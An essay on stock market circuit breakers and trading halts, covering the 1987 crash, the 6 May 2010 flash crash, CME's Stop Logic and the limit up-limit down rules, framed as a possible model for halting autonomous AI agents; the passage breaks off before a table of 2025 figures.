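# Stopping instead of taking over: market circuit breakers as a model for halting autonomous AI

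## What a trading halt does, and how stopping differs from taking over

A trading halt stops the buying and selling of one share, or of every share on an exchange, for anything from a few seconds to the rest of the day. Exchanges usually halt trading with a circuit breaker, a rule set in advance that automatically stops or limits trading when a measured quantity, nearly always a price, crosses a threshold. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after a record one-day crash. Other exchanges followed, and when Clapham, Gomber and colleagues surveyed 44 trading venues around the world in 2016 for *Circuit Breakers*, 38 had them.

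Trading programs act faster than people can follow, and so do some AI agents, meaning AI systems that take one action after another towards a goal without a person approving each step. Several proposals would halt such agents the way exchanges halt trading. Whether that could work depends a good deal on why it works in markets, when it does. ("Circuit breaker" also names a software pattern that cuts off calls to a failing service, and a technique for training language models to break off harmful output; neither is the subject here.)

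### The order book, and what a halt does to it

An exchange keeps an order book for each share it trades, which lists the waiting buy and sell orders by price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book if nobody on the other side meets it. A market order takes the best price available at once. The exchange's computer, called the matching engine, pairs each incoming order with waiting orders, starting with the best price and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Each trade happens at the waiting order's price, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) points out in a worked example, so a large order can trade at several prices in a row. An order that the matching engine never processes has no effect.

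Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell without moving the price far. Take an invented share with these buy orders waiting, and a trader who sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares:

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Shares the seller unloads |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 300 |
| $9.99 | 200 | 200 |
| $9.95 | 500 | 500 |
| $9.80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $9.50 | 400 | 0 |

The seller gets about $9.89 a share on average. The last trade is at $9.80, two percent below the first, even though nothing has happened to the company. The best price now available to the next seller is $9.50. Someone selling 300 shares would have got $10.00 for all of them, so the book was liquid for a small seller but not for a large one. It can also thin quickly, because buyers may cancel their waiting orders at any time.

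With a circuit breaker that permits no trade more than one percent below $10.00, the matching engine fills the first 1,000 shares, at $10.00, $9.99 and $9.95, and then stops because the next buyer offers only $9.80. Trading halts for five minutes with the other 1,000 shares unsold. During the halt, traders who still think the share is worth about $10 notice that somebody wants to sell, and they send in buy orders for 1,000 shares at $9.97. The exchange then holds a reopening auction, which pools the orders collected during the halt and restarts trading at a single price, here $9.97.

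The halt only gave buyers time to arrive. If none do, perhaps because the seller had heard bad news before everyone else, the auction settles at $9.80 and the halt has only delayed the fall. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a UK government study of the policy, says only that letting orders build up and then executing them in a batch "may" give better prices and lower volatility. Clapham and colleagues cite several studies of real halts in which prices were more volatile afterward and several others in which they were less volatile.

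### Taking over, stopping, or running on within limits

When a fast automated system misbehaves, a person can take over and do the task by hand, a person or a rule can stop the system, or the system can keep running within tighter limits.

Markets mostly do the last two. Eight of the exchanges in the 2016 survey named order rejection as their main safeguard. The matching engine rejects any order that would trade outside a permitted price range and continues to process the rest. The Saudi exchange set that range at 10 percent. Takeover is less common, though the New York Stock Exchange switched some shares to manual trading in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

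*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft flight decks, makes the classic argument against relying on a human operator to take over. Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching becomes an inexperienced operator. He has to step in when the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual, and he lacks the feel for its current state that manual operators used to build up by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Designers also cannot rely on him to notice the trouble, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. And no one can check a computer's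 decisions in real time when it makes them faster, and from more data, than a human can.

Stopping a market requires less knowledge than taking over its trading. Whoever stops it does not need to know the right price of any share or what order to send next, only that something is wrong, and a price threshold can detect that without a person. A needless halt does harm, since investors cannot sell or adjust their hedges while it lasts, but a clumsy takeover can make the original fault worse.

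Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process at all. A stock market is fairly easy to stop by comparison, because shares need no active control while trading is halted.

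### What people do before and after

Clapham and colleagues found no discretionary circuit breakers in their survey. All 47 mechanisms on the share markets were triggered when a price met or crossed a threshold. Officials do have some powers to halt trading when they see trouble, and exchanges also halt individual shares so that traders can digest important company news.

People exercise their judgement before a halt, when they choose the threshold that triggers it. At 22 of the 37 venues that answered the question, the exchange had introduced circuit breakers on its own initiative. The regulator had introduced them at four, and the two had worked together at eleven. More than half of the venues did not regularly review their rules. Of the 15 that did, 12 had changed something in the previous three years, so some rules at the other venues may also need changing. A few exchanges keep their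 exact thresholds secret so that traders cannot trigger a halt on purpose.

Regulators had little guidance when setting the numbers for circuit breakers and relied "largely on intuition and trial and error", the MIT finance professor Hui Chen said in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. In 2025, PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* reported new EU standards with more detailed advice on calibration, based on factors including a share's volatility, its liquidity and the number of orders in its book.

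A trading halt lets people step in before trading restarts. When a circuit breaker pauses trading in a single US stock, the pause lasts five minutes, and the exchange that lists the stock can add another five if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance, according to *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. At Deutsche Börse, staff end an extended interruption manually. During a pause, traders have a few minutes to cancel orders, send new ones, or find out what their own programs have been doing.

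### October 1987 and the first whole-market halts

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31 percent between the close on Tuesday 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. It fell 22.6 percent on that Monday alone. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady. The task force had 60 days to explain the crash.

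Its report, usually called the Brady report, put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a large investor follows a formula for selling as prices fall, regardless of how low they already are. The report estimated that the formulas called for sales of $20 to $30 billion within a few days. Each investor had assumed that there would be buyers, and there might have been if only one of them had needed to sell. The report calls this the "illusion of liquidity". It is the same problem as in the invented order book above, but on a national scale and with everybody selling at once.

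The New York Stock Exchange had specialists, dealers assigned to particular shares, whose job was to step in and keep trading orderly by buying when others sold. On Monday, October 19, 1987, they bought just under $486 million of stock, out of nearly $21 billion in total sales. In a sample of 50 large companies, 30 percent of the specialists were net sellers that day, and 82 percent were on Tuesday. The Brady report called it understandable that specialists would not sacrifice their capital in what must have looked like a hopeless effort.

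On Tuesday, several exchanges halted trading without a joint plan. Much of the selling was in stock index futures, contracts traded in Chicago whose value follows a share index. Index arbitrageurs normally kept the futures in line with the shares in New York by buying whichever was cheaper and selling the other. That morning the New York exchange barred brokerage firms from using its automated order system for such trades on their own account. Without those buyers, the main futures contract fell 27 percent between 10:00 and 12:15. An options exchange in Chicago had suspended trading at 11:45 because too few of the underlying shares were trading in New York. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its futures too, partly because of a rumour that the New York exchange was about to close.

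The Dow then rose 125 points in 45 minutes while the futures were shut, which suggests that halting one market alone doesn't always do harm. The halt had cut off most of the portfolio insurers, and investors no longer saw alarmingly cheap futures. When the futures reopened shortly after one o'clock, the insurers resumed selling them, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The market began to recover at about two o'clock, after several large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

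The Brady commission concluded that shares, futures and options were economically a single market, and that exchanges should halt them together. Barring arbitrage held back some selling of shares in New York, but it also took buyers away from the futures, and the collapsing futures price then frightened off people who might have bought shares. A joint halt would prevent selling from moving to another of these markets. It would also give everyone time to settle debts and check who was still solvent, which mattered on a day when false rumours about failing clearinghouses, the firms that guarantee trades, had nearly frozen credit. The commission acknowledged that halts trap investors who want to get out, but it argued that trading stops anyway in a violent enough market, and that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

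In May 1988 a working group of the Treasury and the main financial regulators proposed specific thresholds for halting trading, and the exchanges adopted them that October. All share, options and index futures trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day (then about 12 percent), and for two more hours if it fell 400 (about 20 percent). Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said he hoped never to see the rule used. Robert Kirby, who had sat on the Brady commission, thought a 250-point fall was far too late to stop trading. He said of investors that "they must be out the window ledge by then", the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. He preferred 15-minute halts after a fall of 100 points, which would happen often enough for traders to get used to them.

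The first halt under these rules, on 27 October 1997, came too early. By then the exchanges had raised the lower threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.5 percent of the Dow. The working group had expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near their original percentages. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed half an hour later. Prices then fell fast enough to reach the second threshold, 550 points, by 3:30, and the exchanges closed for the day.

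Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) found that the markets had been working properly and that no halt had been necessary. They also suspected that the prospect of the second halt had helped trigger it, since investors who feared an early close may have hurried to sell. In April 1998 the exchanges changed the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent, recalculated in points every quarter. The thresholds are now 7, 13 and 20 percent, measured on the broader S&P 500 index.

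## 6 May 2010: a five-second halt, manual trading and firms' own pauses

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger a halt of the whole US stock market. The lowest threshold for such a halt was still a 10 percent fall, and the Dow fell at most 9.16 percent below the previous day's close that afternoon. But share prices fell and recovered within about 20 minutes, faster than ever before, and shares in some healthy companies traded for one cent.

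Smaller safeguards did operate. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted its main stock index future for five seconds. The New York Stock Exchange switched many shares from automatic to manual trading. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Futures prices began to recover within a minute of the CME halt. If the halt caused the recovery, it is the most encouraging case of a very short halt.

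The official account comes from the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. They released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains both.

### The afternoon by the clock

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. It trades only on CME's electronic platform, and one contract was worth about $55,000 in May 2010. Professional traders use it as the quickest gauge of the whole market, so share prices usually follow it within moments.

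The market was already falling on 6 May, mostly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The media named the company as Waddell & Reed, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. No trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in one day that year. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a program would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 10,000, and 4,500 after a minute in which it traded 50,000.

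Large sellers limit themselves to a share of the volume so that they don't swamp the market. On most days this works, because heavy trading means many buyers. Gary Gensler, the chairman of the CFTC, said at the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) that the same setting might have spread the order over several hours on another day. On 6 May volume was about ten times normal, and the program finished in around 20 minutes. According to the official account, some of that volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passing contracts back and forth. So the program sold faster while real buyers grew scarcer.

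Other contracts went to arbitrageurs, who sold the equivalent shares in New York and so carried the selling from one market into the other.

The times below are in New York time. They come from the final staff report, the Senate hearing, and SEC chairman Mary Schapiro's (2010) written testimony, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The Dow is down 161 points, about 1.5 percent |
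| 2:32 | The mutual fund's program starts selling E-minis |
| 2:42 | The Dow is down 3.9 percent and begins to drop steeply |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting orders to buy E-minis are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the morning's level, and CME halts trading in them |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading restarts |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, 573 points below its 2:42 level |
| about 2:48 | The Dow has regained 543 points |
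| 2:51 | The mutual fund's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |
| 4:00 | The Dow closes down 3.2 percent |

Several market participants told Euromoney that the mutual fund's sale did not cause the crash, and the regulators' preliminary findings mention that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's selling program sent only orders that waited for a buyer, which take nothing out of the order book. But *The Flash Crash*, an academic study of that afternoon's futures trading by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that two economists, Menkveld and Yueshen, studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once. On that evidence, the program was using up buy orders as well as adding to the queue of sellers.

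### How Stop Logic works

CME's Stop Logic, the safeguard that halted the E-mini, is named after the stop orders it guards against. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, or to buy once it rises to one. If the E-mini trades at 1,061 while stop orders to sell are waiting at 1,061, 1,060 and 1,059, the trade triggers the first, which sells at 1,060 and triggers the second, which sells at 1,059 and triggers the third. When the order book is almost empty, such a chain could push the price down a long way before anyone had time to send a new order.

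The procedure in May 2010 was this:

1. When a trade was about to set off a series of stop orders, the matching engine compared the prices they would reach with a permitted range. For the E-mini the range was 6 index points in either direction, about half a percent.
2. If the stop orders would have pushed the price outside the range, the engine stopped matching and went into what CME calls a reserve state.
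3. The reserve state lasted five seconds for the E-mini and up to 20 seconds for other contracts. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the engine executed none of them.
4. A reopening auction then set a single starting price, by the same method that CME uses at the start of each trading day, and normal trading resumed.

The safeguard was therefore triggered at 2:45:28 because the next price move threatened to be a large one. The E-mini had already lost more than 5 percent, well over 50 points, in a few minutes without triggering it, since a decline made of many small steps can pass through a safeguard of this kind.

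CME put the halt at 6 points, the limit of its "no bust" range. To bust a trade is to cancel it after the fact, and the exchange had decided in advance that it might have to do this if a price jumped further. It cancelled no futures trades on 6 May.

Stop Logic had already halted the E-mini several times in similar conditions during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

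### What anyone could do in five seconds

A person could do very little in five seconds. Someone watching a screen might have noticed that prices had stopped moving and perhaps pressed a button to cancel his orders, but he could not have found out who was selling or why. Two weeks later, with close to 100 people working on the inquiry, Schapiro admitted to the senators that the SEC still did not know exactly what had caused the crash.

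Five seconds is a long time for a trading program. High-frequency traders send orders within milliseconds, so their programs could have cancelled and replaced orders hundreds of times during the halt. If a program had stopped buying because the price was dropping too fast, the halt stopped the drop. Arbitrage programs could compare the frozen futures price with share prices in New York. In the reopening auction, a large seller no longer had to sell to one buyer at a time, at lower and lower prices, in a nearly empty order book.

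The regulators seem to have understood the difference. Gensler described the short halts in futures as time for buy or sell orders to arrive. Schapiro said the five-minute halts she wanted for single shares would let "human intervention" come back into the market.

It is harder to say whether the five seconds caused the recovery. CME's executive chairman, Terrence Duffy, told the Senate Banking Committee that the halt had allowed the market "to locate liquidity and to stabilize", and he recommended Stop Logic to other exchanges. He also insisted that the E-mini had been a leading indicator of the fall in shares, not its cause, and that CME's markets had led the recovery. CME had an obvious interest in these claims, but the regulators' final report gives much the same account of the halt, in which selling pressure eased during the five seconds, buying interest grew, and prices stabilised when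 trading restarted.

The best evidence for the halt is how few buy orders were left in the order book. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or about 2,700 a minute. At that rate, the program alone would have used up the remaining buy orders in less than half a minute unless new ones arrived, and many others were also selling.

The price recovered even though the big seller was still selling. When trading restarted, its program had about 40,000 contracts left, more than it had sold before the halt, and it sold them in under six minutes while the price was rising. So buyers must have come back in large numbers. They had an opportunity to return during the halt, and the auction set a price at which they could trade.

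Buyers might have come back without the halt, though. Stop Logic triggers when the book is emptiest and the price is about to jump, and a price that has just fallen 5 percent for no good reason is likely to bounce sooner or later. Kirilenko and colleagues discuss a theory, due to Huang and Wang, in which dealers can hold only so much, so the price drops until it is low enough to make the risk worth taking, and the crash ends when they buy. By Duffy's own account, the E-mini reached its low at 2:45:50, which would be 17 seconds after trading restarted. The halt may have slowed the fall and let buyers gather, or the market may have been going to turn in that minute whatever the exchange did.

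The 2008 activations might help settle the question if someone compared price movements after each one with those after equally sharp falls that narrowly missed the trigger. Without such a comparison, the halt on 6 May is a single well-documented success, and how much of it was luck is unknown. The halt very probably prevented a deeper drop in the E-mini over the next few seconds, but the case that it turned the market around is weaker.

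The halt did not immediately stop share prices from falling. The Dow kept falling for more than a minute after the E-mini reopened, and Duffy showed the senators a chart in which 3M's share price kept dropping after the E-mini had started to rise. The worst trades in individual shares also came after 2:45.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people suspected that high-frequency trading programs had caused the crash, or had made it worse by pulling out of the market. Kirilenko and colleagues could check this for the E-mini because they had CME's confidential record of every trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days.

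The researchers first identified the middlemen, accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position. Each had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, 3 to 5 May. On average over those days, its closing position also had to be within 5 percent of its daily volume from its opening position, and its position during the day could differ from the closing one by only about 0.5 percent of volume. The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, some 190 on an average day, Market Makers. Because they sorted accounts by behaviour before the crash, an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group, and the change would show in that group's trading.

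The High Frequency Traders' share of trading volume fell from about 34 percent on the earlier days to 29 percent on the day of the crash, but total volume more than doubled, so they must have traded at least two thirds more contracts than usual. They did not hold on to these contracts. Their combined position never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and that of the Market Makers never went above 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors were trying to buy. The High Frequency Traders and Market Makers could not have absorbed that, and most of it went to a group classed in the study as Opportunistic Traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs selling shares in New York at the same time.

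To find out whether the programs changed their behaviour, the researchers fitted this equation to every second of trading:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i)/0.25 + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20

Here y is the number of contracts a group holds, and Δy is the change in that number during one second. Δp is the change in price, divided by 0.25 because the E-mini moves in steps of a quarter of a point. The coefficients β(i) measure how a group's buying or selling is related to price changes in the same second and in each of the 20 seconds before it. The other terms account for the group's latest trades and its tendency to return to a small position, and ε is the part of Δy that the equation doesn't explain.

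From second to second, Market Makers bought when the price fell and sold when it rose, as dealers traditionally do. High Frequency Traders did the opposite, and on the days before the crash, the price tended to rise again in the second after they bought and to stay higher for the next 20 seconds. The researchers connect this with a theory in which the fastest programs trade against other traders' outdated orders just before the price moves. High Frequency Traders kept to their pattern during the crash, but Market Makers did not.

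So the fastest programs traded on 6 May as they did every day, and they had never held a large position through a falling market. That is only partly reassuring, because shortly before the halt they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply as they did. The Market Makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the halt. The study cannot show how much of the drop the fast programs' sales caused, since prices and positions affect each other, and the researchers say they draw no causal conclusions from the baseline equation.

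The study and the official report are also not independent sources. Kirilenko worked for the CFTC at the time, and the regulators based part of their account of the E-mini on an early version of his paper.

### New York slows down while other exchanges trade on

The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, called a liquidity replenishment point. When a share's price moved far enough, the exchange stopped automatic matching of orders in that share and switched to a manual auction. A designated market maker, the successor to the specialists of 1987, then looked for more buyers or sellers before automatic trading resumed. New orders could still come in, and the exchange kept displaying its quotes. Its chief operating officer, Larry Leibowitz, compared the change to taking an aircraft off autopilot in turbulence.

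This happened 100 to 200 times on a normal day and lasted a few seconds at most. Schapiro explained in her testimony that on a day of steep falls a share could stay in slow mode much longer, or return to automatic trading and drop out again almost at once.

A CME future trades only at CME, so halting it there halts it everywhere. A share listed in New York traded on several exchanges and dozens of other venues, and the others did not slow down when New York did. SEC rules normally require an exchange to pass an order to whichever exchange displays the best price, but they let it ignore the quotes of an exchange in slow mode. For example, a $40 share might be in slow mode in New York, where a buyer is bidding $38, while the only bid left on another exchange is one cent. An order to sell at the best available price could then skip the $38 bid and trade for a cent.

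Such bids existed because some market makers had to offer both to buy and to sell at all times, but their prices didn't have to be close to the market price. A firm that didn't want to trade could post what traders call stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent and an offer to sell at $100,000.

Eric Noll of Nasdaq told the Senate Banking Committee that other exchanges had taken slow mode as a sign of trouble in New York. They sent their orders elsewhere, and so did Arca, the New York exchange's electronic affiliate. Leibowitz, testifying just before Noll, had defended slow mode. He said that the New York exchange's share of trading between 2:40 and 3:00 was 5 percentage points higher than usual for that time of day. It did not have to cancel any of its own trades afterwards, and 85 percent of the trades that other venues cancelled were in securities it did not list.

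His figures are weaker evidence than they look. If slow mode drove desperate sell orders to other exchanges, the absurd trades would have happened there, so his critics would also expect New York to have a clean record. The 85 percent is better evidence, because it suggests that securities without the New York safeguard did worse. But about 70 percent of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, baskets of shares that trade like a single share, and almost all of those were listed on Arca. Comparing securities that New York listed with those it did not therefore mostly means comparing companies with funds, and funds had their own problems that day. The higher market share is evidence that orders didn't leave New York in general, but it doesn't show what happened to a particular stock while it was in slow mode.

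The regulators' staffs took neither side in May, saying that slow mode might have drained buyers from the market or might have brought new ones in. Noll and Leibowitz, who competed for the same orders, did agree that the remedy was for all exchanges to pause trading in a share at the same time. Leibowitz conceded that his exchange's safeguard was "only truly effective if observed by other trading venues".

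A different rule also let an exchange stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly failed to answer within one second, a step known as declaring self-help. Nasdaq declared it against Arca at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, which made the buyers waiting on Arca harder to reach. Leibowitz said he could find nothing wrong with Arca's systems. BATS, another electronic exchange, declared self-help against Arca at 2:47, when the Dow was at its low, and a quick call between the two exchanges cleared the matter up.

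### Firms that paused themselves

Most of the buy and sell orders on an electronic exchange come from firms that earn a little on each trade and rarely hold anything for long. According to the regulators' final report, many of these firms' programs stopped automatically that afternoon when prices moved past internal limits, so that traders and risk managers could look at the situation before going on.

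The staff then had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of faulty data, how much their firm had already lost, and whether its systems could cope with the volume. Because everything was falling at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others switched to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of the shares they normally dealt in because volume had risen almost tenfold.

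The switch to manual trading was a very clear test of human takeover, and it went as Bainbridge had predicted in 1983. The people who took over had to work in unusual conditions with data they did not trust, and they could not match the speed that the programs had been built to handle.

Stopping was reasonable for each firm, because a firm that keeps buying on bad data can go bankrupt. Schapiro acknowledged that firms which withdrew may have acted properly under the rules, since their risk models may have indicated that the market was too dangerous. But a firm that stops also removes its buy orders, and when many firms do so within a minute, the sell orders that keep arriving run into stub quotes. CME's halt prevented selling as well as buying, whereas a firm's own pause stopped only that firm and left everyone else trading in a thinner market.

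The losses were very uneven. About 86 percent of securities never fell 10 percent below their 2:40 price. But Procter & Gamble fell as much as 36 percent, and one company's shares opened above $40, traded at a cent, and closed above $40 again. More than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds temporarily lost over half their value, though bond funds were largely unaffected. This may be because dealers in stock funds protect themselves by trading the shares inside the fund, and stopped quoting once they could no longer do that safely, a possibility regulators were looking into in May. Stop orders from individual investors made the declines worse, because they turned into orders to sell at any price just as buyers disappeared.

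It is uncertain how much of this the firms' pauses caused. When Schapiro testified, her evidence that dealers had withdrawn was partly anecdotal and partly inferred from the large number of trades against stub quotes. The inference is sensible, since nobody sells at a cent while a better bid is within reach. But slow mode in New York or self-help against Arca could also have produced these trades, and both occurred within the same few minutes as the pauses. The New York exchange reported that its designated market makers, who had formal duties, had taken part as much as usual. At the hearing, Schapiro had no evidence that any firm with such duties had abandoned them. Many of the firms that mattered most had no such duties, because exchanges had been dropping them for years. Schapiro wanted to consider restoring some of them.

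### More than 20,000 cancelled trades

By the time the market closed at four o'clock, prices were mostly sensible again, but the trades at a cent a share still stood, as did trades at $100,000 a share in five securities, including Apple.

That evening officials from the stock exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 percent or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. According to the final report, there were over 20,000 such trades in more than 300 securities. Schapiro put the number of securities at 326 and said about 59 percent of the cancelled trades had taken place on Nasdaq. The exchanges could cancel the trades because a share trade in 2010 took three business days to settle, so no money or shares had yet changed hands.

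The rule saved many people from ruinous sales, but nobody knew about the 60 percent cutoff while trading. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15.90 got it back, but someone who sold it for $16.10 did not. Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee that the number felt "quite arbitrary". Senator Jim Bunning, who had worked in the markets for 31 years, called the cancellations a bailout for people who had chosen to sell at any price.

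Cancelling trades also hurts people who buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed. Suppose a dealer buys that $40 share at $10 during the crash and sells it a moment later at $25, expecting to make $15. In the evening the exchanges cancel his purchase, which was 75 percent below the earlier price, but let his sale stand, because it was only 37.5 percent below. He now has to buy a share at $40 to deliver the one he sold at $25, so he loses $15. According to the final report, firms worried about this, among other things, when deciding whether to restart their programs. Uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would cancel helped keep buyers away that afternoon.

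Exchanges had cancelled trades before 6 May too. Leibowitz said that electronic exchanges had cancelled hundreds of thousands of trades since 2008, including some in Cisco, the network equipment maker, whose shares had traded down to a cent late that year. He saw any need to cancel trades as a sign that the market was not working properly.

In futures, a halt had prevented the worst trades, while in shares much of the remedy was to cancel them afterwards. Schapiro wanted the share markets to rely more on halts. Within two weeks the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10 percent in five minutes, the forerunner of the rules now in force. She expected this to reduce cancellations dramatically but not eliminate them, because people would still make mistakes entering orders. For those cases, she asked the exchanges for cancellation rules that traders could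 read in advance.

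## The limit up-limit down rules for single stocks

Five weeks after the flash crash, on 10 June 2010, the SEC approved the five-minute pauses that the exchanges had proposed as a stopgap. A pause began when a share's price fell more than 10 percent below its highest level of the past five minutes, or rose more than 10 percent above its lowest (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017, *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*). The exchanges later extended the rule from the S&P 500 to nearly all listed shares. Its weakness was that a pause could begin only after somebody had traded at a bad price. A single mistyped order could also stop trading in a share that had nothing wrong with it.

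In April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA filed a replacement, the limit up-limit down plan. It sets a price band for each stock, forbids trades outside it, and pauses trading only if the price gets stuck at the edge of the band. The SEC approved the plan in May 2012 for a one-year trial that was to begin by February 2013, as Posner reported in *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The trial began on 8 April 2013. The SEC extended it six times before making the plan permanent on 11 April 2019, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

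### From reference price to restart

The bands depend on a reference price, the average price of a share's trades over the past five minutes. Two data processors, which combine the quotes and trades of all US exchanges, recalculate the average continuously. They adopt a new reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent, and they keep each one for at least 30 seconds. If nobody trades for five minutes, the old reference price stays in effect. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) includes the plan's full wording as an attachment.

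Because the average follows the price, the bands stop sudden moves but not slow ones. If a share trades steadily and loses 1 percent a minute, the five-minute average stays only about 2.5 percent above the current price. Even with the delays in updating, the price never reaches a band set 5 percent below the average. The share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

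The width of the band depends on the type of share and its previous closing price:

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large US companies, along with exchange-traded funds that trade more than $2 million a day. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else, including all leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily return of a share or an index. The bands for leveraged funds are multiples of the normal percentages. Bands double for Tier 1 and for the cheapest Tier 2 shares in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. The bands apply only during regular hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

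A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25.00, for example, may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. A fund tries to sell 10,000 shares quickly and fills every buy order down to $23.75, but 3,000 shares remain unsold. The next buyer is bidding $23.50, which is below the band, so the processors publish that bid with a flag showing that nobody can trade with it. The fund's remaining shares stay on offer at $23.75, which is now the lowest offer on any exchange and equals the band's lower limit. The share enters a limit state, and a 15-second timer starts.

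Four seconds later, a dealer's program buys all 3,000 shares at $23.75. The limit state ends, and trading continues without a pause. The same would happen if the fund cancelled its order.

Now suppose buyers take only 2,000 of the 3,000 shares within the 15 seconds. The limit state clears only if the whole quote trades or disappears, so the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, and all other venues stop too. Traders can still enter and cancel orders, but no order executes. The listing exchange then holds a reopening auction, sometimes after extending the pause by another five minutes. Under reforms that followed the failures of 24 August 2015, no other venue may restart before that auction.

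If the auction price is $23.00, this becomes the new reference price, and the bands move to $21.85 and $24.15. Because the bands move and the plan sets no lowest price for the day, a company's stock can fall as far as investors think bad news warrants. The plan slows the fall by holding an auction whenever the price gets stuck at the lower band.

Other rules apply when trading cannot restart normally. If a pause is still running in the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange goes straight to its closing procedure instead of reopening the share. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening the share, trading restarts from the edge of the band where it stopped, with bands three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds.

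A straddle state is a milder condition, in which one side of the market is outside the band and the other is inside it. With the same $25.00 share, the best bid might be $23.50 and the best offer $26.00. Nobody can sell to that bidder, but no seller is offering shares at the lower band either, so no countdown starts. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal, which is one of the few decisions the daytime rules leave to a person.

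### One limit state in nine becomes a pause

The exchanges publish a yearly count of all these events. These are the totals from the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), LULD being the usual abbreviation for limit up-limit down:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Pauses per 100 limit states | 11.7 | 11.1 | |
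| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +17.7% |

On a median day in 2025 there were 313 limit states and 37 pauses. About 17 percent of the pauses came in the first 15 minutes of trading, which make up 4 percent of the day.

The million straddle states are less alarming than they look. The committee regards them as a sign of wide quotes, mostly just after the opening, when few people have posted serious prices. In its figures, 59 percent of them occurred in the middle of the day, but that period lasts almost six hours. Straddle states were about 13 times as frequent per minute in the first 15 minutes of trading as in the middle of the day.

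Limit states were concentrated in smaller companies. The committee reports averages for each part of the day, and adding them up gives these daily figures for five groups in 2025:

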